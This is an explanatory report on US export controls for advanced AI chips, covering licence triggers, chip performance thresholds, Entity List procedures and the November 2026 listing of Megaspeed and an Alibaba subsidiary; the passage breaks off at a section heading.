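# Export controls on AI chips and models sold to foreign AI companies: entity designations, licence presumptions and trade-talk suspensions

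## How export licences work and which AI chips need one

Export controls are laws that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run large AI models, mainly to keep those chips out of China. The permission is a licence, which lets a named exporter send specified goods to a specified recipient for a specified use. Most American exports don't need one. Whether the sale of an AI chip does depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The rules also cover many sales that involve no American company.

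The present legal basis for US export controls is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation law. The Act allows officials to keep a list of controlled items, forbid unauthorised shipments and require licences, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers most US export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, software and technology with possible military use.

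The EAR apply to exports from the United States to another country, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's recipient or use within a single foreign country. If a server is shipped from Texas to Singapore, then sent to Jakarta and transferred to another company there, it goes through all three, and each step can need its own licence. Renting out a chip's computing power traditionally counted as none of them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces that position to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014 and narrowed only in November 2026.

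### When a sale needs a licence

In every case, an exporter must first determine whether the transaction requires a licence. If it does, the exporter checks whether a published exception lifts the requirement. If none does, the exporter needs to know how officials will judge the application.

Four things can trigger the licence requirement, and the most common is the combination of item and destination. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a five-character code, the reasons for control and the countries to which those reasons apply. Items that fall under the EAR but are not on the list are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them are in 4A090. An exporter can ship an H100, the AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, to a German company in Germany without a licence, but not to anybody in China.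 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the destinations that require a licence, as they have stood since 19 November 2026. They are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Thailand and the countries that the United States places in groups associated with national-security risk (D:1), missile proliferation (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5, which includes China).

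Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on who the buyer is. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and bodies to which nobody may sell listed items without a licence, even if those items would otherwise need none. AI chips can also need a licence because of where the buyer is headquartered, even if the buyer is not on the list. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* dates this rule to 17 November 2023. Since then, sellers have needed a licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even when the chips go to its operations elsewhere, such as a Chinese firm's German subsidiary.

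Whether an item needs a licence can also depend on how it will be used. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. Controls of this kind depend on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be used in this way, so a seller gains no protection by avoiding obvious questions. BIS publishes lists of "red flags" that should prompt those questions.

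The last trigger is an "is informed" letter, named after the wording in several sections of the EAR that require a licence whenever BIS has informed an exporter that it needs one. BIS writes to a particular company to say that a named item, buyer or use now needs a licence. The requirement binds the recipient at once, without a published rule. Nvidia received such a letter about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, some six weeks before the first general chip rule. The letters appeal to officials because they are fast, but competitors who got no letter are free to carry on, and outsiders learn of the restriction only if the recipient discloses it. BIS can also inform everyone at once, as it did in the October 2022 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). There it told all "U.S. persons" that they need a licence to support the development or production of certain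 advanced chips in China, even if they cannot determine what the chips are for.

An exception may remove a licence requirement, but there have always been few exceptions for AI chips. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists three that remained available under the October 2022 rule, covering servicing and replacement parts, government use, and certain basic technology and software. In 2023 BIS added another, Notified Advanced Computing, which lets exporters of certain weaker or non-data-centre chips notify BIS before shipping instead of applying for a licence.

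If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials follow a review policy published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect approval, while case-by-case review carries no such expectation. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them sufficient reason to grant the licence. The October 2022 rule put most chip applications for China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept that presumption for Macau and the D:5 countries. It adopted a presumption of approval for the other destinations it added, provided that the buyer had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

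### How American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI processors in California, and TSMC, a contract chipmaker, makes them mostly in Taiwan. A finished chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer without passing through the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still treats it as subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods produced with specified US technology, software or equipment.

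Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item must meet two tests, one for what it is and how it was made, and one for where it is going or who will receive it. A chip meets the production requirement if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a "major component" is itself such a product. The rule defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Every leading-edge factory, including TSMC's, uses American deposition, etching and inspection machines, so an advanced chip meets the production requirement on the plant criterion alone. The chip must also meet the performance limits of 3A090 or a related entry. For the destination test, the advanced computing version of the rule now covers every country, a feature that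 Morrison Foerster highlights as having survived the November 2026 changes.

An item can be under the EAR without needing a licence. The foreign direct product rule determines only whether BIS has jurisdiction, and the four triggers then determine whether a particular shipment needs a licence. For example, an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Germany is under the EAR but needs no licence. A chip can also be under the EAR even if no US company designed it. If a Shanghai company designs a chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it, the chip is covered because of the machines used in the factory.

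In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also began requiring a licence to export from China any technology for making advanced AI chips that a Chinese-headquartered company had developed with American design software. Chip designers nearly everywhere use such software, so a Chinese firm may need US permission to send its chip design to a factory in Taiwan. BIS justified the rule by pointing to earlier Chinese-designed chips that had ended up supporting China's military modernisation.

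Versions of the rule for companies on the Entity List cover more products. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended control to foreign-made items that perform well below the level of an AI chip for 28 Chinese entities it had already listed. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) describes an older basis for control that does not depend on how goods are made. Foreign goods that contain controlled American parts come under the regulations once those parts exceed a set share, or in some cases in any quantity.

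A contract chipmaker may not know how fast its customer's chip will run. Since January 2025 it has had to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes on a "16/14 nanometer" process or better falls in the top grade of 3A090 and is meant for data centres. It can rebut the presumption if an approved or authorised designer attests to the chip's performance, or if it shows that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and that the chipmaker or an approved company did the packaging. In November 2026 BIS restricted these options for some designers in countries where AI chips need a licence.

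### How BIS measures a chip

Entry 3A090 classifies chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic they can do, and their performance density, which measures how much they can do for a given area of silicon.

The arithmetic in question is the multiply-accumulate operation, D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the work of training or running a neural network. BIS takes the chip's theoretical peak number of these per second, in trillions, and calls it MacTOPS. The formula is then:

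TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The 2 is there because manufacturers by convention count one multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter using a manufacturer's datasheet can therefore leave out the 2 and multiply the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length. If the two numbers being multiplied have different bit lengths, the longer one is used. Including bit length stops a maker from escaping the limit by quoting a different number format. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If formats yield different values, the highest one counts. Faster figures that rely on sparsity, which means skipping zeros, do not count. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

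Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies on the chip. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, which in practice means the modern three-dimensional kind. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's running edition of the rules, gave these thresholds in August 2026, and BIS announced no change to them in November:

| Grade | TPP | Performance density |
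|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both grades if their TPP is below 4,800, so most gaming hardware is in neither. At 4,800 or more, they are in grade .a but can use the notification exception. The exception is also available for data-centre chips in grade .b, but not for the most powerful data-centre chips.

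The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit, so its density is irrelevant. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion. Its TPP is 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 threshold.

Nvidia designed the H20 around these thresholds, including those in the density column. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 line but above 1,600, so its density must also stay under 3.2, which requires more than 740 square millimetres of logic die (2,368 ÷ 3.2). The H20 reportedly uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with most of the arithmetic disabled, which would put its density at about 2.9. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 avoids the controls only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of die. Standard lithography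 machines cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so 2,400 is close to a hard limit for a single-die chip that avoids the controls.

A fixed performance threshold encourages chipmakers to design products that fall just below it. The 2022 version of BIS's rule 3A090 covered only chips that had both high processing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS removed the link-speed criterion and added a performance density test. Without the density test, a buyer could connect many small chips, each below the limit, and get much the same computing power as from restricted chips.

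TPP does not measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which is often the bottleneck when a model is answering users rather than being trained. Since December 2024 BIS has controlled high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked kind that AI chips use, under a third grade, 3A090.c. But that grade does not cover memory in the same package as a processor when the package's main function is processing, so the H20's ample memory did not bring it under the published control. When BIS decided in April 2025 to require a licence for the H20, it sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter.

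### The chip rules by date

BIS has changed its position on AI chips about ten times in four years.

- October 2022: BIS created entry 3A090, a supercomputer end-use control and two new foreign direct product rules, all aimed at China.
- January 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2023 update to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* added Macau.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the thresholds, extended the chip controls to several dozen more countries and tied them to the location of a buyer's headquarters.
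- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought in controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for top-grade chips and controls on some AI models.
- January 2025, a day later: BIS introduced the presumption that contract chipmakers must rebut.
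- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- April 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) revisited the presumption for chipmakers, and the date after which outside designers must have applied for approval moved from 13 April to 31 December 2026.
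- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

Many of these were interim final rules, which take legal effect first and collect public comments afterwards. ECRA exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to consult beforehand. Companies complained about the practice after October 2022. One commenter thought the rule was so complex that only a handful of specialists could follow it, and that cautious firms would therefore give up lawful sales. BIS rejected that description, though it did simplify the calculation for 3A090. It largely defended the timing, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile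 parts for supercomputers. The concern about stockpiling is fair, but the practice can leave companies only days to work out what they may ship.

### What officials say the controls are for

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) directs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control items that could serve military programmes threatening the United States or its allies, help spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine human rights. In 2022 BIS justified controls on AI chips under this mandate by citing their use in nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, battlefield decision-making and mass surveillance. It said it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

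The controls have never been confined to military buyers, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that they cannot be, because the Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion works to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, so a seller cannot tell from the buyer's name how a chip will end up being used. By November 2026, BIS was presenting its newest restrictions as a way to undermine the ability of companies headquartered in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, because it considers them less dangerous. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies' frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes, and that reading is hard to dispute from the text of the rules. This broader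 aim also changes what counts as success, since controls that slowed every Chinese AI company without affecting the army's modest needs would achieve it while failing in the older aim of restricting the military.

In its 2026 press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also commits to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate purposes. A broad licence requirement works against this commercial goal.

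The "Super Intelligence" in that title means ordinary AI. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for artificial intelligence (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). An "advanced SI semiconductor" in a recent BIS document is what older documents call an advanced AI chip.

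## How a foreign company is put on the Entity List

The Entity List covers foreign research institutes, government bodies and individuals as well as companies. BIS first published it in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might pass goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. It could hardly have listed an AI laboratory on the original grounds. BIS also gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal in 2008.

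### From a proposal to a published rule

Any department on the End-User Review Committee can propose a listing at any time, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the committee also reviews the existing list once a year. The government does not have to tell the company about a proposal. Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy are the other permanent members, and Treasury joins where appropriate.

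BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the legal standard that the proposal must meet. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. American courts use the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in cases about police stops, where it means that an officer needs more than a hunch. Officials must therefore be able to state their grounds, but they don't have to do so publicly. They also don't need to find that the company has done anything, because a significant risk is enough.

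Section 744.11 gives examples of conduct that can put a company on the list. They include supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons in ways contrary to US interests, and obstructing an end-use check, a visit by US officials to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. The broadest example is conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, if the committee believes that reviewing the company's purchases in advance would help BIS prevent violations. A company can also be listed because of circumstances outside its control, for instance when its government keeps blocking inspections. The only firm exclusion is for US persons, whom BIS may not list under this section.

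The committee then votes. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, adding an entry takes a simple majority, which is three departments whether or not Treasury takes part. Removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one department on the committee can keep a company on the list. A department that loses a vote can appeal to more senior interagency bodies and finally to the president.

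The vote has no effect on suppliers until BIS publishes a rule. This gives Commerce some control over timing, and BIS can leave a listing unpublished, as it reportedly has with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. BIS can also publish a rule without warning, because ECRA exempts it from consulting beforehand.

The last step is fast, as the November 2026 listing of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other firms shows. The Federal Register put the rule on public display at 4:15 p.m. on 23 November, and it took effect that day, two days before formal publication (日本時事新聞, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒*, 2026, a Japanese news report).

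From that moment, a supplier in any country needed a licence to send a covered item if one of the seven was a party to the transaction. Parties include the purchaser, the end user and anyone who receives the goods along the way. A distributor in Penang that bought American servers for a listed firm to use would also need a licence, even though it is not listed itself. BIS allows almost none of the usual licence exceptions for listed companies, apart from some for civil aviation safety in India and Pakistan.

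BIS let goods continue on the old terms only if they were already in transit by 23 November and arrived by 23 December. Goods counted as in transit if a carrier had loaded them or was taking them to the port under an actual order.

### What an entry contains

Each entry is listed under a country and gives the company's name, aliases and addresses. Separate columns state which items need a licence and the licence review policy, both of which can differ between companies. For all seven firms in the Megaspeed rule, BIS set a presumption of denial and required a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", which includes ordinary American office equipment as well as AI chips.

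Aliases and addresses matter because a company can easily change its name. In the November rule BIS gave "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies. Two of the Malaysian firms, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, have the same three addresses, including unit B0342 in a commercial complex in Johor. The third Malaysian firm, MSFusion, has an address at B0341. A supplier that gets an order from an unfamiliar company in the same corridor therefore has reason to suspect a connection to the listed firms. BIS can also list an address alone if many listed companies share it or if BIS doesn't know the name of the company there. The restrictions then apply to everyone who uses that address.

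If a customer may be acting as an agent or shell for a listed company, BIS can send suppliers an "is informed" letter under section 744.11 without another committee vote. Officials can also give this notice orally, as long as they confirm it in writing within two working days.

An ordinary entry restricts only items subject to the EAR. A chip made in Taiwan that falls below the AI-chip thresholds may not be subject to the EAR, in which case a listed company can buy it freely. BIS closes this gap for selected companies by adding a footnote to their entries. Each footnote applies its own version of the foreign direct product rule.

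Footnote 1 covers Huawei and its affiliates. It requires a factory abroad to get a licence to supply Huawei with chips made using specified American technology or tools, although BIS judges applications for equipment below the 5G level case by case. Footnote 3 covers military buyers connected with Russia and Belarus.

Footnote 4 matters most for AI. BIS created it in October 2022 for companies involved in supercomputing and has since attached it to designers of AI chips. A chip designer with this footnote has great difficulty getting its chips made by TSMC or any other foreign factory that uses American machines, even when the chips are not advanced. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) describes a possible gap in the November listing. An entry without footnote 4 would leave such a gap.

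Footnote 5, from December 2024, concerns chipmaking machines. Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the seller. BIS largely exempted toolmakers headquartered in some thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation it wanted.

### What a listing leaves alone

A listing restricts what others may send to a company. It does not freeze the company's money, stop Americans from importing its products, or prevent it from publishing AI models. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, released the weights of its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025, six months after BIS listed it, and anybody in the United States could download them. Openly published American research and software are generally outside the EAR, so a listed company can also keep using PyTorch, free software widely used to build AI models.

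People often confuse the Entity List with three other American lists, which have different effects:

| List | Kept by | Main effect on a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Suppliers need a licence for the items named in the entry |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Suppliers need a licence, but only for specified items |
| Section 1260H list | Defense Department | The Pentagon may not contract with the company; exporters need no extra licence |
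| Specially Designated Nationals List | Treasury | Assets within US reach are frozen, and Americans may have almost no dealings with the company |

BIS (2020) began the Military End-User List with 102 names, 57 under China and 45 under Russia. It warned that the list was not exhaustive, so a seller who knows that an unlisted customer is a military end user may still need a licence. For most countries, the restrictions are narrower than those on the Entity List. BIS explains in training slides that they cover only certain entries on the Commerce Control List for China, but everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus.

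The Section 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorisation law for 2021, identifies companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The Pentagon announced new designations in June 2026 in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The contracting ban took effect at the end of that month. A company can be on this list and still buy American goods on the same terms as before.

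Treasury sanctions are far harsher than placement on the Entity List. BIS describes the Entity List as a way to monitor trade, including trade in less sensitive items, whereas Treasury's main list cuts a company off from the dollar economy. Treasury also keeps a narrower list of companies whose securities Americans may not buy. SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, had been on the Entity List for two years when it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong in December 2021. It postponed the sale only when Treasury added it to this narrower list.

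### Which AI companies BIS has listed, and why

In October 2019, BIS added the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to the Entity List. The same rule covered five other companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. BIS cited human rights, saying that they had all taken part in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It promised case-by-case review for a few categories of goods rather than applying a blanket presumption of denial.

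By 2022 the stated reasons for listing companies had become military. *Export restrictions imposed on 36 entities* covers a December 2022 rule that restricted exports to Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of memory chips, and to many companies that design or sell AI chips, including Cambricon, one of China's best-known designers. BIS said that most of the 36 had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and that many of the AI chip companies were government organisations or had close ties to them.

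In October 2023, on the day it tightened the chip thresholds, BIS listed Biren and Moore Threads with their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Both companies design graphics processors that compete with Nvidia's. BIS's reason this time was that they were developing advanced computing chips, which it linked to advanced weapons and surveillance. It added footnote 4 to their listings so that foreign factories could not replace the American suppliers.

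BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, was the first Chinese large-language-model start-up on the list. BIS said that Zhipu and its subsidiaries advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not seriously affect its business. A separate rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), added 14 more entities in China and two in Singapore. One was the chip designer Sophgo, added after investigators found that a Huawei AI processor contained a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo.

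In March 2025 the Trump administration listed about 80 entities, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that publishes much of its work. BIS cited the development of large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, and the academy protested that this had no factual basis. In the same round, BIS listed six units of Inspur, a large server maker, for what it described as work on supercomputers for the Chinese military. BIS had listed the parent group two years earlier but not these units, one of which was in Taiwan. A separate rule later that year addressed whether a listing should extend automatically to such subsidiaries.

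BIS's reasons for listing companies have moved closer to AI itself. It listed SenseTime over the use of its products in Xinjiang, and Biren over the chips it designed. It listed Zhipu and the Beijing Academy over their research on AI models, because of what the military might gain from those models. This concern may well be sound, given China's policy of military-civil fusion, but it could apply to almost any capable AI laboratory in China. BIS has named no military project or customer in its published reasons for listing Zhipu, so an outsider can't tell why it chose Zhipu and left several of its competitors alone.

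BIS then stopped adding to the list for a time. It published 14 rules in 2026 up to the Megaspeed case, and 日本時事新聞 found from their titles that only two dealt with the Entity List. Both shortened it, removing a Turkish company and two addresses of a Hong Kong company.

### Megaspeed and the Alibaba unit

Megaspeed ran data centres in South-East Asia and was a major customer of Nvidia. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described their inquiry into the company in a joint statement dated 16 November 2026 and released the next day. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The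 Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Whether Megaspeed needed licences for its chips depends partly on who owns it. Until 19 November 2026, a company based in Singapore or Malaysia could generally buy top AI chips without a licence, but a company with a Chinese parent could not. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, described 7Road as owned by the Chinese government, and alleged that chips were reaching China through shell companies. The office based these allegations on a press investigation. The alias in BIS's entry supports a connection with the 7Road name, but BIS has not published an account of the companies' ownership.

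Nvidia's role is disputed. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that the authorities had already sought records on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*. Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that. Both could be true, because Nvidia's chips mostly reach data centres inside servers that other companies build and sell, so a refusal by Nvidia does not stop every supplier. An Entity List entry does bind those suppliers, which is a good argument for having listed Megaspeed in 2025.

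It is harder to establish why that took until November 2026. The New York Times, relying largely on unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted the contact. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* collects the claims and the replies. By this account, the staff declined a meeting, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", and Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Commerce says it acted by the book. These events could reflect improper pressure or an ordinary decision to let prosecutors go first.

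The delay became a political problem in November 2026, when the press reported a relationship between Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later, President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it". BIS published the listing within a week of the joint statement.

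In the rule, BIS relied on the "significant risk" that the seven firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised uses or users. It did not accuse them of having diverted anything. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS named no chips, sites or recipients. No criminal charges against Megaspeed were public at the start of December.

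The most prominent of the other firms is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud-computing group. Liang found its connection to Megaspeed in corporate records. Under an agreement of 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security for contractual obligations. The pledge shows a financial relationship, but not that any chip went to China. If Alibaba was paying to use computers in Malaysia, that would not in itself have required a licence in 2024.

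Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", saying Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and promised to use all legal avenues. Its denial may be true, but it doesn't rebut the finding, because BIS has to show a risk, and a company with a perfect record can still pose one. Megaspeed says it obeys US export law. Before the listing, it also said it had cooperated with inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible count would be the best evidence of whether the chips are in the racks.

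Malaysia's trade ministry has raised a more basic objection. It reportedly recognises only MSFusion and Speedmatrix as Malaysian companies and has no record of PT Megaspeed International operating in the country's data centres. The Taiwanese report *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (蕃新聞, 2026) relays this from a Thai newspaper and notes that the ministry's original statement could not be found. The objection seems plausible because "PT" is the usual prefix for a limited company in Indonesia. BIS may have listed an Indonesian company at its Malaysian addresses, but it has not explained the listing.

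### Getting off the list, and the problem of secret evidence

Alibaba has few legal options. Apex can write to the chair of the End-User Review Committee and ask to be removed from the list, giving its reasons. It would have to persuade every department that it no longer poses a significant risk. BIS's written reply is the final decision.

In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese entity from the list, along with six aliases of another. In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS said it did so after a "review of additional information". It did not say what the information was, so the decision gives other companies little idea of what would get them removed.

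A listed company has limited recourse in court. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which American judges normally review whether an agency had adequate evidence and reasons. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang that BIS had listed over forced labour, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, because a company making that argument must show that officials plainly overstepped the statute. A factual mistake by BIS would rarely meet that standard.

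Listed companies therefore complain that they have to rebut evidence they have never seen. The government has a good reason to withhold the evidence before publication, because a company that knows a listing is coming can stock up. The $787 million of imports that Bloomberg reported suggests how much can be shipped while officials deliberate. This reason no longer applies once the rule is in force.

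The government's remaining argument for withholding its reasons is that it must protect intelligence sources and criminal inquiries. Both can be real concerns, and the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed when BIS listed it. But days earlier the two departments had published a timeline of that same investigation because they wanted to answer press reports. They could presumably have given Apex a summary of the unclassified grounds as well. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington required similar disclosure in another context, holding that the government must show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its American wind farms. Foreign companies with no property in the United States have a weaker constitutional claim, but the disclosure would be no harder to provide. BIS already has procedures for protecting national security information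 when a court reviews its actions.

Judges can examine the evidence behind the Pentagon's lists, so those cases give some idea of what closer review of the Entity List would find. In 2021 a judge suspended the designation of the smartphone maker Xiaomi under the law that preceded Section 1260H. The department had relied on a Chinese government award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI, and it soon dropped the case. In 2025, however, courts upheld the Section 1260H designations of Hesai, which makes laser sensors, and the drone maker DJI. So the evidence is probably weak in some secret files but not in others, and judges can tell which without crippling the system. There is a strong argument for keeping the evidence from a company before it is listed, but a much weaker one for never giving it even a summary, particularly when BIS relies on a risk and any single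 department can block removal.

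## Subsidiaries, parents and the 50 per cent rule

An Entity List entry applies to the company it names, and a subsidiary is legally a different company. For most of the list's history, a supplier could therefore sell a listed company's subsidiary items it could not sell the parent, unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too. BIS called this the "legally distinct" standard. A branch office is legally part of the company that runs it, so a listing covered branches in the same country, even those trading under another name.

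Even a listed company's branch could fall outside the licence requirement if it was in another country. The Federal Register (2025) gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. Suppliers could sell to that office without a licence unless BIS had also listed it or there was information that the goods were meant for the listed company.

JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* notes that, under BIS's earlier guidance, the restrictions still applied if the buyer was acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell" to pass goods to the listed company. That is hard to show for a particular order, and setting up a new company is cheap. For this reason, Matthew Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, called the lack of an ownership rule "frustrating" in a webinar held by the data company Kharon (2025). BIS could respond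 only by listing subsidiaries one by one, as it did with Inspur's.

### What the Affiliates Rule covers

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, one day after it took effect. The rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50 per cent. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027.

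Owners count towards the 50 per cent threshold if they are on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or part of Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals List, mainly the programmes on Russia, Belarus and terrorism. BIS left out its Unverified List, which names companies whose use of American goods it could not check. It also left out people and companies under denial orders, because those orders have a separate procedure for related parties. The rule does not apply to American subsidiaries of listed companies.

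Restrictions on a listed company pass down to its subsidiaries but, as Thompson Hine (2025) point out, cover its parent only if the entry says so. Even with the 50 per cent rule in force, the November 2026 listing of Apex would not by itself restrict sales to Alibaba, though it would cover any foreign company in which Apex held half the shares.

The rule would also extend a listing to the company's branches in every foreign country, including the Malaysian sales office. Before the rule, only three entries on the Entity List had worldwide effect.

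### Adding up the owners

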